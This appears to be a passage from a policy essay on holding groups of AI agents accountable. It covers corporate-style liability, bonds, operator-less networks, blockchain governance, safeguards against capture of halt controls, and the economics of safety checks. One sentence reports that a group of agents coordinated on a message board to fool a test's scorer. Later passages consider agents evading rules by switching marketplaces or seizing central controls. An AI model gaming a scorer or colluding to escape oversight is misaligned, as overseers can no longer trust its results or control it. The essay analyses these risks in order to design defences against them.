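When many people contribute to a harm and no employee is clearly at fault, company law can hold the firm liable. Tomašev and colleagues take this as evidence that the same problem is solvable for groups of AI agents. The idea draws on the philosopher Christian List, who argues that some organisations are agents in their own right. In an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, List says that to be an agent, a group must have some representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd crossing a square doesn't qualify, even if it moves in patterns that nobody planned.

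OpenAI's July agents arguably came close. They shared an understanding of the test through their message board, most of them were trying to fool its scorer, and they acted together to do so. The customers that jam D with repeated requests are more like the crowd. The four agents behind the financial report fall in between, since the goal is A's and the others may not know it.

The duty to detect new capabilities also should not depend on whether a group has become an agent, because a group can gain a capability without becoming one. List describes a study by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who invented a student who always gave the class's most common answer on an exam. The invented student did much better on average than the real ones, but it had no goals and could do nothing else. A network of agents might likewise find security flaws that no member could find alone, just by pooling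 answers and without becoming an agent itself.

If a group does qualify, someone still has to pay for the harm it causes. List notes that a court can take a corporation's assets, and asks what the equivalent would be for AI. Hadfield and Koh reply that an agent with legal personality would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. A group that forms for one report has no such assets. The market could require the group to deposit a bond before starting, but owners might then put up a small bond and leave a large loss unpaid, as people sometimes do with shell companies. It would be safer to let victims claim on the bond first and on the owners for the rest.

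### A network with no operator

Most of these proposals assume that someone runs the market. If A finds D's card on D's own website and sends the task directly, no operator can hold a bond, record the exchange or block D. Agents might also leave a strict marketplace for a laxer one.

| Proposal | With no operator | If agents move to a laxer marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules and monitoring | Mostly disappear | Stop at the marketplace's boundary |
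| Safety certificates | Still work if callers ask for them | Still work with callers who ask |
| Registers and licences | Still bind owners within the law's reach | Fail if the owner moves abroad too |
| Private regulators | Can inspect owners but not the whole network | Lose customers to lenient rivals abroad |
| Insurance | Works if customers or the law require it | Works if customers still require it |
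| Liability of the group | Needs owners whom victims can identify | Needs courts that cooperate across borders |

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) tries to replace the operator with a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The design separates the powers to write an agent's rules, carry out a task and judge the result. An independent check comes before anyone releases a result or takes an irreversible step, and disputes go to an organisation whose members vote through the blockchain. Separating these powers is sensible, because an agent that judges its own work can approve its own mistakes. But the rules bind only agents that join. The main demonstration, a cross-border financial settlement, is a worked example, not a live trial. Ruan also works for the foundation behind the system, which has its own digital token to promote.

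A more practical approach is to attach conditions to the services that agents need. Much as Yelp turns away agents without a paid licence, banks, cloud companies and large tool providers could refuse agents without a verified owner and insurance, whichever marketplace they work through. An agent could still join a lax marketplace, but it would have trouble renting a computer or collecting its fee. This would not stop a criminal with stolen credentials or a model running on private machines, and it would need agreement between countries. Tomašev and colleagues call for common minimum standards so that misaligned agents cannot escape the rules by moving elsewhere.

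Baronchelli thinks a single ruler is less likely than a few large platforms that each strictly govern their own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If a group of agents spans two platforms, each platform could blame the other's agents. The platforms could agree in advance that the one hosting the orchestrator leads any investigation, and that each will stop its own agents at the other's request until someone has reviewed the evidence.

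### Capture, size, price and timing

Anyone who can halt thousands of businesses is a target for bribery, hacking and pressure. Tomašev and colleagues fear that powerful people, or even a highly capable group of agents, could take over the central controls. Evans and colleagues appeal to the principle behind constitutional government, that power must check power. Suppose three bodies each have a 5% chance of being under someone else's control, and a general pause needs the consent of two. The chance that an intruder controls at least two is about 0.7%. Halts need not become less reliable, either. If all three bodies are honest and each has an 80% chance of responding in time, at least two will do so about 90% of the time. Both figures assume that the bodies are independent, so they shouldn't all take advice from the same AI model.

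Admission rules tend to favour large firms. A cloud company can easily afford a £20,000 bond, but someone selling one specialist agent may not be able to. Chiodo and Müller's thresholds would put most of the burden on large companies, and Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules that take account of size. But exempting every small agent would leave a serious gap, because a dangerous group may consist entirely of small agents. It would be better to ask everyone for basic information, such as a verified owner and an emergency contact, and to base more demanding requirements on the risk of the task.

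Safety checks also cost money, and careful agents may lose work to careless ones. Bariach and Law compare careful agents to fishing boats that turn back to protect whales while a few others carry on and take the catch. Suppose D charges £1.10 for a task, including 10p for checks, and a careless rival charges £1. If the rival has a 1% chance of costing its customer £50, the customer's expected cost is £1.50, and D should win the work if it has a certificate that shows the difference.

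A certificate won't help if the £50 loss falls on a stranger, as the manufacturer's did, because the customer still saves 10p. Tomašev and colleagues would charge agents for the harm they impose on others, which here would add 50p to the rival's price. They admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance. A rough charge would still be fairer to D than none, and liability could correct some of the errors later.

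Open trade between strangers' agents is probably still rare, and rules that suit today's agents may not suit later ones. These are good reasons to delay expensive or rigid measures, such as compulsory monitoring by unproven methods, but weaker reasons to delay identity, tracing and stop requests, which are cheap and would be useful however agents develop. Companies will also find these harder to add once millions of agents depend on standards that lack them. For example, US share trading had no single audit trail until ten years after the flash crash.
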